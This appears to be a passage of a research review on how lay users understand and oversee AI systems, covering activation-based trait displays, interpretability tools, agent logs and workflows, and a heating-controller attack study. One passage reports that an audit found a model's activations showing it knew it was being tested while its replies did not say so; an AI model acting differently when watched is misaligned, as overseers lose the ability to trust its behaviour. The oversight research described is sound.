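The instructions are also less clear than the reply suggests. The instruction on the final form was to rate each trait "now that you've observed the conversation", and the researchers note elsewhere that they didn't ask about any particular part of it. They chose the average as the main measure because they thought it fitted the task best, and it is the only measure on which the updated display clearly beat the fixed one. The study wasn't preregistered, so readers can't check whether the researchers made that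 choice before seeing the results.

A more ordinary explanation is that the displays taught people how to use the rating scale. Without a display, people can't know what +6 for empathy means in the software's units. After seeing one chart, they know, for instance, that most wedges are short, and might give less extreme ratings. The 2025 study fits this explanation because people's predictions followed the scores fairly well but were at the wrong level. Karny and colleagues acknowledged in that study that the coarse rating scale might have made the predictions look too extreme.

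Researchers could separate these explanations fairly easily by hiding the display at the end and asking people to predict how the chatbot would respond to new messages, such as whether it would agree with a false statement. They could also have independent readers rate the replies without seeing the scores. In the 2026 study, three people rated some of the system prompts Claude had written, and their ratings were usually within about a point, out of ten, of the requested level. Nobody compared the scores with human ratings of Llama's replies.

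Even a better test on this model would not show how far the results apply elsewhere. The directions are specific to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much smaller than the models behind the main commercial chatbots. People chatted for 20 minutes in total, but one of the researchers' main worries is unhealthy relationships with companion chatbots, which tend to develop over weeks or months.

### How far to trust the readings now

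AI companies have their own reasons to read activations. Lindsey, of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that models now do more of their reasoning without showing it in their output. The company's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps. Reading a model's output may therefore catch fewer problems in future, which makes inspecting its activations more urgent.

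Lindsey says it is also more urgent to improve and evaluate the methods for doing this. Two of Anthropic's tools illustrate where these methods can give wrong readings.

A natural language autoencoder translates a model's activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one from two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, on the principle that a good description should preserve what was in the activations.

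The descriptions became more informative during training and helped in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They revealed cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its replies didn't mention this. They can also show what a model has inferred about its user, such as gender or occupation. TalkTuner also shows such inferences, but only for traits its designers chose in advance.

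However, the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable. A description could contain enough information for a good reconstruction and still include a false statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see how the model's behaviour changed.

Tools that produce single words have a similar problem. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey report early results from an improved method for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers. The method is similar in approach to the word grid in PatchLens, and part of the improvement comes from discarding groups of activations that give poor readings and filtering out spurious words.

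An auditor who gets a strange reading can rerun the prompt or try another tool, but the tenant would see one sentence, such as "the model believes this user will not check the deadline", and have no simple way to test it. The sentence would also be more persuasive than a dial. The experiments with written explanations suggest that fluent text makes people follow an AI more without making them more accurate. For lay users, Viégas and Wattenberg's plain gauges may be safer than a running commentary, as long as they show when a reading is uncertain.

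Users would also have to trust whoever supplies the display. With most commercial chatbots, only the company can read the activations. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could make its product look safer by understating sycophancy on the chart, and users who had learned to rely on the chart might then believe more of what the chatbot wrote.

The tenant could not tell from any of the six traits in the 2026 display whether the chatbot had made up a deadline. The 2025 version included a score for hallucination, meaning invented information, which the 2026 version leaves out. In the researchers' checks, the level of hallucination they had asked for explained only 34% of the variation in that score. This was the lowest figure among the eight traits, compared with 73% to 90% for traits such as empathy and formality.

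## Following what an AI agent did

An AI agent carries out a task by taking many steps in other software, such as opening pages, filling in forms and picking options. The user has to follow these steps, rather than judge a single answer as with a chatbot. Users are often doing something else while the agent works, since they handed over the task to save effort.

Suppose the tenant types, "Book a train to Leeds for my sister's wedding on Saturday 12 June, a hotel for that night and a train back on Sunday, all under £250." The agent works for six minutes, takes 40 steps and spends £231. It chooses a non-refundable ticket, a train that arrives 40 minutes before the ceremony, and a hotel by the station rather than near the venue. It also books the hotel for Friday night by mistake, because the hotel's form opens with Friday's date already filled in.

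The tenant neither asked for those three choices nor ruled them out. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, argue that this is unavoidable because people delegate in short instructions that leave the agent to decide how to do the task. They identified 23 kinds of failure in Reddit posts and asked 73 experienced users of agents to rate them. The failures rated most severe were also the ones users thought hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about described scenarios, not a test of what people notice, but the hotel booking fits the pattern because it would leave the tenant without a bed on Saturday and yet looks like any other booking.

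### Logs, links and summaries

Agents commonly show a log of their steps during the run and a summary at the end. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The participants found its log wordy and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. Ten of the twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry showing that three items had gone into a shopping cart, but the cart held only two.

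In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) measured how much of a log a user needs to see to check an agent's answer. They went through 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps needed for that check. The average run had about 12 steps, of which three were needed. The rest were mostly failed attempts, scrolling and loading pages. At that rate, about ten of the 40 lines in the tenant's log would be worth reading, and nothing would distinguish them from the rest.

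Shorter records lose information the tenant needs. A summary such as "Trains and hotel booked for £231, within budget" is true but omits the date. A link to the hotel's website may open the page without the dates and filters the agent used. Zhang and colleagues' tool reopens the important pages as the agent left them, with the evidence highlighted, so a user can spot and correct a wrong setting there. In a test with 14 people, the tool reduced the time and effort of checking, although the comparison covered only the tasks people completed correctly.

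A better layout also makes a log quicker to search. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) timed eight people as they looked up facts about finished runs, such as where the agent had spent its time. People took 90 seconds per question with the new display and 145 with an existing one. They got 93% of the questions right with the new display and 80% with the existing one, though one person's score of 50% accounts for part of that gap. Unlike the tenant, these people knew from the questions what to look for.

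Even a readable list of steps may omit the reasons for them. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), users of a spreadsheet agent liked seeing its work divided into steps. But one complained that it didn't explain "why it chose that [specific] option" when there were several, and three wanted to ask follow-up questions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites an earlier interview study in which 17 developers who use agents for a living described relying on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than reviewing everything.

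### Using the wait

An agent's run gives the user some free time, but often not enough to do anything with. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. The participants couldn't tell how long a run would take. One said it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, which felt like wasted time, and most found the log hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work and seven to their phones or social media, then had trouble getting back into the agent's task. One participant without a technical background, who said "I basically trust it", had stopped trying to follow the agent.

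Users wanted help they could ignore. The researchers first tried cards that appeared while users waited and vanished afterwards, but these grabbed too much attention. The final design, Sidecar, is a small chat window in the same browser tab as the agent. It can read the agent's conversation, log and unfinished work but can't change any of them, so users can think aloud in it without triggering an unwanted action.

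Sidecar lists two kinds of suggestion below the chat. Some show decisions the agent made without instructions. If someone asks for a web page to organise a shared meal, for example, Sidecar might show the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes per guest. Others offer ideas to explore, such as keeping track of allergies. The user can open a suggestion, ask about it and prepare the next instruction while the agent is still working.

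The researchers tested Sidecar on 16 people from a large technology company. Half made short videos and half built simple web tools. Each person did one task with Sidecar and one without, spending about 15 minutes on each.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Attention felt fragmented (out of 7) | 6 | 3 |
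| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of (out of 7) | 4 | 6 |
| Mental demand (out of 7) | 2.5 | 5 |

People's judgement improved mostly in that they noticed what they had failed to specify. Six discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still running, early enough to step in. One of them, who was building a game, said that without Sidecar they had only understood what the agent was doing once they saw the result.

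The suggestions demanded more effort from participants but did not lengthen their waits. Participants enjoyed some of the extra thinking, but they also had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions that ran too far ahead were tiring. One person followed up an idea, saw another arrive and felt caught in a "loop of thinking ahead". A designer who couldn't code got suggestions about an algorithm that she had been happy to leave to the agent. She would rather have known where it got the font. A lay user would probably have the same complaint more often.

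Pu and colleagues recorded where people spent their time and how they felt, but not whether their finished work was better or contained fewer mistakes. Spending less time in other tabs isn't always a benefit. One participant had used a wait to answer a manager's questions, which still needed answers. Five people mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest, so people may pay less attention to the suggestions after a month.

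### Choices the user did not make

With Sidecar, people learn about a choice but don't necessarily see what the alternatives would have led to. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, describes a hypothetical teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the agent's price against the website and has the agent buy the tickets. On arrival, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state.

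The price was right for the request as written but wrong for this class. A more capable agent could make the same mistake, since the request didn't include where the children lived. The agent could ask about every such choice, but then the teacher would spend the run answering questions. The researchers propose a path map, displayed after the run, that shows the choices the agent made, the alternatives, and the result of each. The teacher would see one price for residents and another for visitors.

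They tested the idea on data analysis, where one question can have many defensible answers. One question was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Nine reasonable analyses of the same data, differing in choices such as the statistical method, gave results ranging from negative to positive.

The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For another they saw either three analyses or all nine, in a grid with a column for each analysis and a row for each choice. They gave an estimate before and after, and the researchers calculated how far the result had moved it:

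weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (result shown − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 7 has given that result a weight of 0.7. When people saw several analyses, they gave an extreme result 0.28 less weight on average. The person in the example would then end at about 4 instead of 7.

People spent about 138 seconds longer on the display with several analyses. They also rated the material as harder to understand, by about 0.7 points on a nine-point scale, and the presentation as more confusing, by about 0.4. Three analyses may be nearly as useful as nine and easier to take in, but the differences between those two versions were too uncertain to tell.

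The experiment favoured path maps, because the single analysis was always an extreme one. If the agent had chosen a typical analysis, seeing the others would have corrected less. The test also doesn't quite match the teacher's problem. It rewarded people for ending up near the middle of the range, whereas the teacher needs the one price that applies to the class. One participant chose the analysis closest to what they already believed, which is a bad way to settle a question of fact, even if it is a reasonable way to pick a hotel.

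There is good reason to show people the alternatives before they ask. When the researchers asked the 48 participants what they would try next, only six named a specific different choice.

Listing the agent's assumptions without their consequences may be less helpful. The final experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster than with the ordinary log, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People can mistake a tidy list of assumptions for proof that someone has checked them. Nobody has compared such a list directly with a path map, so it is a guess that showing the consequences would prevent this.

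### Checks that could not find the mistake

People often check an agent's work, but in ways that would not reveal its problems. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some had deliberately stopped checking when the work seemed unimportant or the AI had done well for a while. Others realized only afterwards that they had been careless, for instance when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist.

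The researchers then had 36 people who could program in Python do six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests didn't catch. The researchers had warned all the participants in the instructions that those tests covered only basic functions.

In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. After a £40 charge and a £40 refund, it would give a balance of £40 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the problem, and neither would a sensible test of cancelled charges. The user could find it by testing only if they thought to try a refund.

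People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes for which the researchers had results. In 65 of the 71 cases they had made some check beyond the required one, so laziness explains few of the failures. But in 23 cases the check was generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35 cases people produced evidence that exposed the mistake, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant. People were often confident even when they failed to fix the mistake, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 cases.

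An obvious failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. However, the second group had just six people and different tasks, and across the whole study, people were no better at finding hidden mistakes after a visible failure than before one. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, which seems fair.

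Seeing their own results may have helped participants more. They got these after three tasks, and the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Their checks were more likely to reveal the mistake, and they were better at recognising it, but they didn't check more often. Practice could explain some of the gain.

These participants could read the agent's work, which most lay users of a coding agent can't. The tenant can check a hotel booking more easily, but could still make the same kind of error. Checking that there are two trains, one hotel and a total below £250 would turn up nothing wrong, so the tenant also needs to compare the hotel date with the wedding date.

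### A finished run that the user can edit

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trace2Flow, a tool that makes such comparisons easier. It turns a finished run into a workflow, a diagram with a box for each step and lines showing which information passed from one step to the next. The user can open a box to see the step's inputs, settings and outputs. They can also change a setting, add or remove a step, and rerun the workflow.

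For the tenant's trip, the diagram would have one box for the outward train, dated 12 June, and another for the hotel, dated 11 June. No line would connect the two dates, because the agent never used the first to set the second. From the missing line, the tenant could see what caused the mistake and fix it by connecting the hotel's date to the train's before using the workflow again. For a trip in July, changing the train's date would then change the hotel's too.

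The same diagram can therefore explain the last task and carry out the next one, because the lines that show where a piece of information came from also determine where it will be sent next time. This gives the tenant a practical reason to open the diagram, much as hospital staff had a reason to use a slide generator that saved them tedious work. To change the destination, the tenant has to find the step that sets it, and may learn how the agent did the task in the process. But if the tenant doesn't notice the mistake, it will stay in the workflow.

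Wu and colleagues tested the tool on 20 people who used agents at least weekly. In each session, participants watched a run and judged whether it had succeeded. They always had the request, the agent's progress and the results, and in half of the sessions they also had the workflow. With the workflow, they remembered more of the agent's main steps (94% compared with 78%) and answered more questions about the process correctly (82% compared with 57%). They judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the workflow and 7 of 23 without it.

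| Task | What was wrong | Spotted without workflow | Spotted with workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort news articles | The request sent each group of articles to the wrong place | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List books | The request left out a separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add customer reviews | The agent added old reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Screen job applicants | The agent took a fictional place in a CV to be in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

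The workflow helped most when the mistake changed the shape of the diagram. The missing sheet appeared as a missing branch, which people could see at a glance, like the highlighted path that ran through a wall in the maze experiments. The fictional place was a mistake about content, so it didn't show in the diagram, which still had the right boxes in the right order.

All the runs that people reviewed contained an error, so someone who called every run a failure would have had a perfect score. The study therefore can't show whether the workflow also makes people suspicious of runs without errors. In the two sessions where people looked only at the workflow, they judged the run wrongly. When they also compared sources, such as the request and the results, they were right in 11 of 13 sessions, though people who compare sources may be more careful anyway.

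These results seem to conflict with those of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in which a flowchart of the run was the worst of three designs for finding errors. People in that study who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach was reasonable. The most likely explanation is that the flowcharts differed in detail. A flowchart of the general approach can look sensible even when one step has gone wrong, whereas Trace2Flow let people open that step and see what had passed through it.

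It is less clear whether the workflow helps with the next task. Participants then did a similar task, either by editing the workflow or by writing a new request while able to refer to the old one. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the workflow, taking 6 minutes 12 seconds on average, and in 13 of 23 with a new request, taking 5 minutes 24 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. Nine people preferred the workflow, six preferred the request and five said that it depended. Six of the seven who had recently used workflow software preferred the workflow. The other 13 were more like the tenant; only three of them preferred it, and some were afraid to change boxes that they didn't understand.

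The study also does not show that reusing a workflow teaches people anything about the agent, because participants answered the questions about the process before they started the second task.

### Four records of the tenant's trip

The tenant could learn about the trip to Leeds from any of these records, but they would reveal different things at different times:

| Record | When the tenant sees it | What the tenant can learn | What it may leave hidden |
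|---|---|---|---|
| Live log | During the six minutes | Every step, including the Friday date on line 27 | Which of the 40 lines matter |
| Final summary | After payment | What the agent booked and the total, in a few seconds | The date and the terms of the ticket |
| List of unrequested choices | During the run or just before payment | The ticket is non-refundable, the train arrives 40 minutes before the wedding, and the hotel is by the station | The Friday date, which the agent never treated as a choice |
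| Editable workflow | After the run, and again before the next trip | The hotel's date doesn't come from the train's | Whether 40 minutes is enough time |

Only the list directly raises the question of the 40 minutes, and only the tenant can answer it, because they know how far the venue is from the station and how often that train is late. The tenant has to see the list before the agent pays, because they can't change the choices once the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket. The agent could search, stop, and show the three choices with the price of an alternative to each, such as £28 more for a refundable ticket.

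It should show the dates on the same screen, copied from the booking pages rather than from the agent's account of what it did. The shopping cart with two items shows why the source matters. With "Wedding: Saturday 12 June" directly above "Hotel: Friday 11 June", the tenant could see the mistake without knowing anything about agents, and correct it before spending any money.

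## A security device in ordinary homes

In most of the experiments so far, people looked at an explanation because a researcher showed it to them and asked for a response. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to ordinary life. The researchers installed an AI system called Squid in ten English homes for seven weeks in early 2023 and asked the 18 participants which of its explanations they used.

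Squid was a heating controller, not a security product, and consisted of a smart valve on one radiator and a web application on a tablet. Security became part of the study in the fourth week, when the researchers began attacking the system and participants had to notice the attacks.

### A straight line and its explanations

The researchers designed Squid for homes where the price of energy changes every half hour. It learned how warm people wanted the room to be at each price, and represented this as a straight line:

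target temperature = preferred temperature if energy were free − price sensitivity × price

Every home started with a preferred temperature of 22°C and a sensitivity of 0.245°C per penny. Squid rounded to the nearest half degree, so it aimed for 19.5°C when a unit of energy cost 10p and 14.5°C when it cost 30p. When someone set a different temperature, Squid kept it for an hour and moved the line relating price to temperature towards that choice. Each home had five of these lines, called profiles, for nights, mornings, weekdays, evenings and weekends.

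This system is simpler than most AI systems, and the app showed nearly all of it. After three weeks, participants ranked six parts of the app from most used (6) to least used (1). After the attacks, they told the researchers how their habits had changed.

| Part of the app | What it showed | Average rank before the attacks | Order of use during the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick access panel | Room temperature, current price and the controls | 6.0 | 1st |
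| Schedule | Which profile applied at what time | 4.1 | 4th |
| Profiles page | The line, and a gauge of price sensitivity | 3.2 | 3rd |
| Upcoming temperatures | Future prices and the temperatures Squid would choose | 2.3 | 5th |
| Notifications | A dated log, in sentences, of changes by the user or by Squid | 2.2 | 2nd |
| Detailed charts | Four interactive charts of how the line had changed and how certain it was | 1.5 | 6th |

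All of this is self-report. The app did record page visits, but the researchers accidentally polluted that record.

Before the attacks, people mostly used the parts that had controls. The detailed charts had none, and users had to follow a link from the profiles page to reach them. One participant, Barış, liked AI for making life easier and found "four graphs for a radiator" too much. Another, Kevin, saw no reason to find out how the system worked as long as the room was comfortable.

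### Six attacks on each home

The researchers told participants that attacks were coming but not when, and offered £10 for each one a household diagnosed. Each home had two attacks of each kind:

- **False choices.** The researchers entered 40 temperature settings of 7.5°C or 10°C within 20 minutes, which dragged the line down. The log listed them as the user's own.
- **Hidden false choices.** They entered the same 40 settings over an hour and hid them from the log. The line and the gauge still changed.
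- **False prices.** They tripled the energy price for five hours. The line stayed where it was, but Squid treated 10p as 30p, which with the starting settings would cut the target from 19.5°C to 14.5°C.

The log, which had been the second least used part of the app, became the main tool for diagnosing attacks. The researchers had encouraged this by demonstrating how to find an attack in the log during their training session. But before that session, two participants had already said they would open the log if something stopped working. "If something goes wrong, then you go to this," said one of them, Isaad.

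Isaad looked in the log for settings that nobody in the house had chosen. That was enough to catch the first kind of attack but neither of the others. Another participant, Maya, considered something an attack only if it showed up in the log.

The line on the profiles page helped people who understood it. Maya once suspected an attack because Squid was aiming for 15°C, then saw from the line that this was normal at 30p. She and another participant, Simone, said they had detected a false-price attack by working out that Squid was responding sensibly to an absurd price.

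The gauge showed how steeply the line fell, on a dial with four blue-green segments in the middle and a red one at each end. Red on the left meant that the room got warmer as energy got more expensive, and red on the right meant that the temperature fell unusually sharply. Some participants misread it. Barış thought that the left end meant "we're keeping cold". Aris thought that red meant "you are spending everything", which is nearly the opposite of what it meant on the right. Klara took red as proof of an attack, but Maya realised that someone could push the dial there just by changing the temperature often.

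Despite these misreadings, the gauge revealed some attacks that the log did not. Debora noticed a hidden attack because the gauge looked wrong when the log looked normal. The paper doesn't report how many attacks people caught or how many false alarms they raised, so it can't show which strategy worked best. People did act on their suspicions. Households reset a single profile an average of 0.7 times in the first three weeks and 6.1 times in the next four.

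### Better mental models, little use of the charts

McAreavey and colleagues compared their participants with those in an earlier study of SmartThermo, a heating controller that learned in the same way. Several SmartThermo users had wrongly believed that it learned which temperature they liked at each time of day, regardless of price. The researchers found no such misunderstanding among Squid's users, who mostly knew what Squid learned from and how it would respond to a price. They showed no particular sign of knowing how a new setting changed the line. Squid's users therefore had a good functional mental model but only part of a structural one.

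The explanations may not have produced this understanding. Participants also had a 30-minute lesson at the start, received four short videos and spoke to a researcher every week. Squid had separate profiles for mornings, evenings and so on, so a belief that it learned by time of day would have been partly right. Still, the comparison suggests that people can understand a system reasonably well while hardly opening its most detailed explanations.

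The researchers conclude that their field may overestimate how willing and able lay users are to engage with explanation tools. In the interviews, Kevin wasn't interested in the explanations. Maya was, but she thought a band showing Squid's uncertainty was the range of temperatures the household found comfortable. One participant asked for a simple explanation with a more detailed one available. Squid already offered this, but nobody noticed that two of the detailed charts were fuller versions of charts elsewhere in the app.

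The participants should have been unusually keen, since all but one had been through higher education, all said they were confident with technology, and each household received £120 in vouchers for finishing. But they had little reason to study Squid. The maze experiments suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against its reward, and the reward was small with one radiator and imaginary energy prices. No participant's choices of temperature showed a statistically significant link to the price, so the charts may have explained a preference that people didn't have. The tablet was also too small to show all four detailed charts at once. The study is good evidence against expecting people to use charts like these, but weaker evidence about explanations in general, because people did use the log.

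At the end, participants still said they wanted to understand the AI systems that affect them. Simone wanted a general idea of how Squid worked, "rather than it being a black box". People can want this and still ignore the charts. They tend to accept an explanation when someone offers it because accepting seems to take no effort, as *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) points out, but opening four charts on a weekday morning does take effort.

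### What the logs record

The largest body of evidence on voluntary use concerns source links, which let people check an AI answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed browsing by 900 American adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the page. People clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages.

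They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for question type and each person's habits, but the data can't prove that the summaries caused it.

The 1% is slightly uncertain. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) counted only the first three links in each summary. The researchers also reran the searches in April to see what the summaries contained, so some links may have differed from those people saw. Even if the true figure were three times as high, people would be leaving the sources unopened about 97% of the time.

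A small laboratory study found more clicking, though still not much. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and did not mention the references. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the students had been asked to check the answers.

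There seem to be no public logs of how often people open a chatbot's reasoning trace or press a "why" button. The nearest figures come from the *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026), which used Anthropic's own models to classify 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of these conversations and checked facts in 8.7%. The rates were lower, at 13% and 5.5%, when Claude had produced something like a document or a program.

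These rates are per conversation, and the sample left out brief exchanges, so they aren't comparable with the 1% for search. They also don't include checking done outside the chat, such as when a tenant compares the deadline a chatbot gave with a paper copy of the lease.

### What people report

People report following links far more often than the browsing data suggest. In a survey of six countries, Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had recently seen AI answers in search results said that they always or often clicked through to the sources. Another 37% said that they sometimes did. The report describes its figures as broadly in line with web-tracking data, but that is hard to accept. Suppose that the 33% clicked just one time in four, that everyone else never clicked, and that all of them saw equally many summaries. The overall rate would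 be

0.33 × 0.25 ≈ 8%

or about eight times the rate in the American browsing data. Some people may have been thinking of ordinary search results, and others may have described what they feel they ought to do.

In the same survey, 46% of people who trusted AI answers said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. This casts doubt on the idea that people use links mainly to check answers they distrust. People who trust the answers may click to read more, or people who click may come to trust the answers because the sources support them.

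Self-reported percentages can also vary widely depending on who is counted. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4% of people say they always or often click from a chatbot to a news source. Press Gazette, a trade publication about journalism, reports 42%. The first figure covers everyone surveyed in 27 markets, and the second covers only people who use chatbots for news. The two figures agree because about 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, and 42% of 9% is about 4%.

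For reasoning traces, the only evidence is participants' comments in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), a study of *Hippo*, a tool that displays a model's reasoning as a tree. One participant said that reading the reasoning "might not be practical" every time. Most said they would want to double-check it when asking for advice about their own lives.

### Rare use at the right moment

Because people make little use of explanations, a designer can't rely on one to deliver a warning. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people predicted whether students would drop out of university, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw it didn't follow it.

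That result is weaker evidence of laziness than it might seem. Everyone had already chosen the right answer to that question, and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. Similarly, in *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), social media users wanted an explanation as soon as they saw an irrelevant recommendation.

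An average rate of use hides this timing. Suppose the tenant sends 100 letters, five of which have a wrong deadline, and opens the source of the deadline for five letters. If those are the five with mistakes, the tenant catches all of them. If the tenant picks letters at random, the expected number caught is

5 × 0.05 = 0.25

In both cases the logged rate would be 5%. The developer would also need to know which letters were wrong to judge whether the feature was useful. More clicks wouldn't necessarily be better. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a tool for finding unfairness in AI systems, found no correlation between how much people used the tool's features and how well they understood it. People hovered over an explanation when they were curious, but also when they were lost.

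One weakness of opening an explanation only when something goes wrong is that the user first has to notice the problem. Squid's users could feel the room getting cold, but a letter with a wrong deadline looks just like one with the right deadline.

The other weakness is that users get little practice. Mara, one of Squid's users, thought she could learn to read any graph if she saw it every month. Someone who opens a gauge twice a year has to work out what red means each time. A timestamped sentence such as "You set the temperature to 7.5°C at 14:05" takes no practice to read, which may partly explain why people turned to the log.

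Software can help with the first weakness by automatically showing the user the relevant part of the log. After the first kind of attack, for instance, Squid could have displayed "40 temperature changes in the last 20 minutes. Was this you?" on the quick access panel, which everyone already used.

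## When understanding repays the time it takes

An explanation is worth the time it takes if it prevents mistakes that would have done more harm than the lost time. None of the studies so far measured everything needed to make that comparison, but their designs differ on a few factors relevant to it. The last column is mostly inference, because few of the researchers followed people through a change in the system.

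| Design | When it appears | Who starts it | What it costs | What the user can predict afterwards | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast on a heart-pump slide | In the team meeting | The software | A glance, or a discussion if doctors disagree with it | Not tested; doctors disagreed about what it meant | When the patient's condition or the model changes |
| Reasons beside an answer | With the answer | The software | Seconds to read, longer to check | Whether this answer is right, if the reasons can prove it | With the next answer |
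| Lesson on how a system works | Before use | A teacher or designer | 5 to 15 extra minutes | What a correction will do, but not where the mistakes are | When the system's design changes |
| Practice with feedback | During use | The user | Dozens of attempts and some costly mistakes | Which outputs will be wrong, if the errors follow a simple rule | When an update moves the errors |
| Questions about loan predictions in a chat | After the prediction | The user | 23 to 40 extra minutes for ten loans | No better sense of which predictions are wrong | With the next applicant, in most cases |
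| Live chart of a chatbot's traits | After every message | The software | Repeated glances away from the reply | Not tested on new replies | With the next message |
| Editable record of an agent's run | After the run | The user | Time to review it, then about 6 minutes to edit it | How the last run worked; the next was not tested | When the task or the websites change |
| Log of a heating controller | At any time | The user, often after something seems wrong | A visit to the app | Little, but it shows what has already changed | Never, as a record of the past |

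The explanations that software gives unprompted mostly take seconds and are useful only briefly. Explanations that stay useful for longer tend to take minutes, and someone has to decide to spend that time. Penda's clinic tool is a partial exception, since clinicians seemed to learn from its brief alerts.

### What an explanation is worth

Decision theory offers a way to compare these designs on one scale. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) measures an explanation's value by how much it improves people's decisions. The method requires a list of possible actions, the facts that determine which action is right, and a score *u*(*a*, *s*) for taking action *a* when the facts are *s*.

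Before testing any explanation, a designer can calculate how much there is to gain:

possible value = *R*(case) − *R*(no case)

*R*(no case) = max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

*R*(case) = E[max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *x*]]

E means the average, and *x* is everything known about a particular case. *R*(no case) is the best score available to someone who has to take the same action every time. *R*(case) is the score of someone who makes perfect use of *x* and picks the best action for each case. The designer then runs an experiment to find out how much people really gain:

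measured value = average score with the explanation − average score without it

Suppose, with invented figures, that the tenant's chatbot gets one deadline in ten wrong, and that each error the tenant fails to notice takes ten minutes to put right. If the tenant sends every letter unchecked, the average loss is one minute per letter. A tenant who read the lease perfectly would lose nothing, so the possible value is one minute per letter. If tenants lose 0.8 minutes per letter without a margin note and 0.5 with one, the note's measured value is 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds, per letter.

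Guo and colleagues also prove that a perfect reasoner who already has all the facts of a case gains nothing from an explanation. The software computes the explanation from those facts and its own prediction, so the explanation adds no information. It can only help people who would otherwise fail to use the information they have, so it is important to find out what people already manage without help. For example, a tenant who reads clause 9 before sending each letter has little to gain from a note that quotes it.

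This helped the researchers make sense of two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, which they did poorly without explanations. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But random highlights raised it by 7, so much of the gain may have had little to do with the content of the explanations. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. According to the reanalysis, most of these explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. The researchers recommend first testing a small group without explanations, which could have predicted this result.

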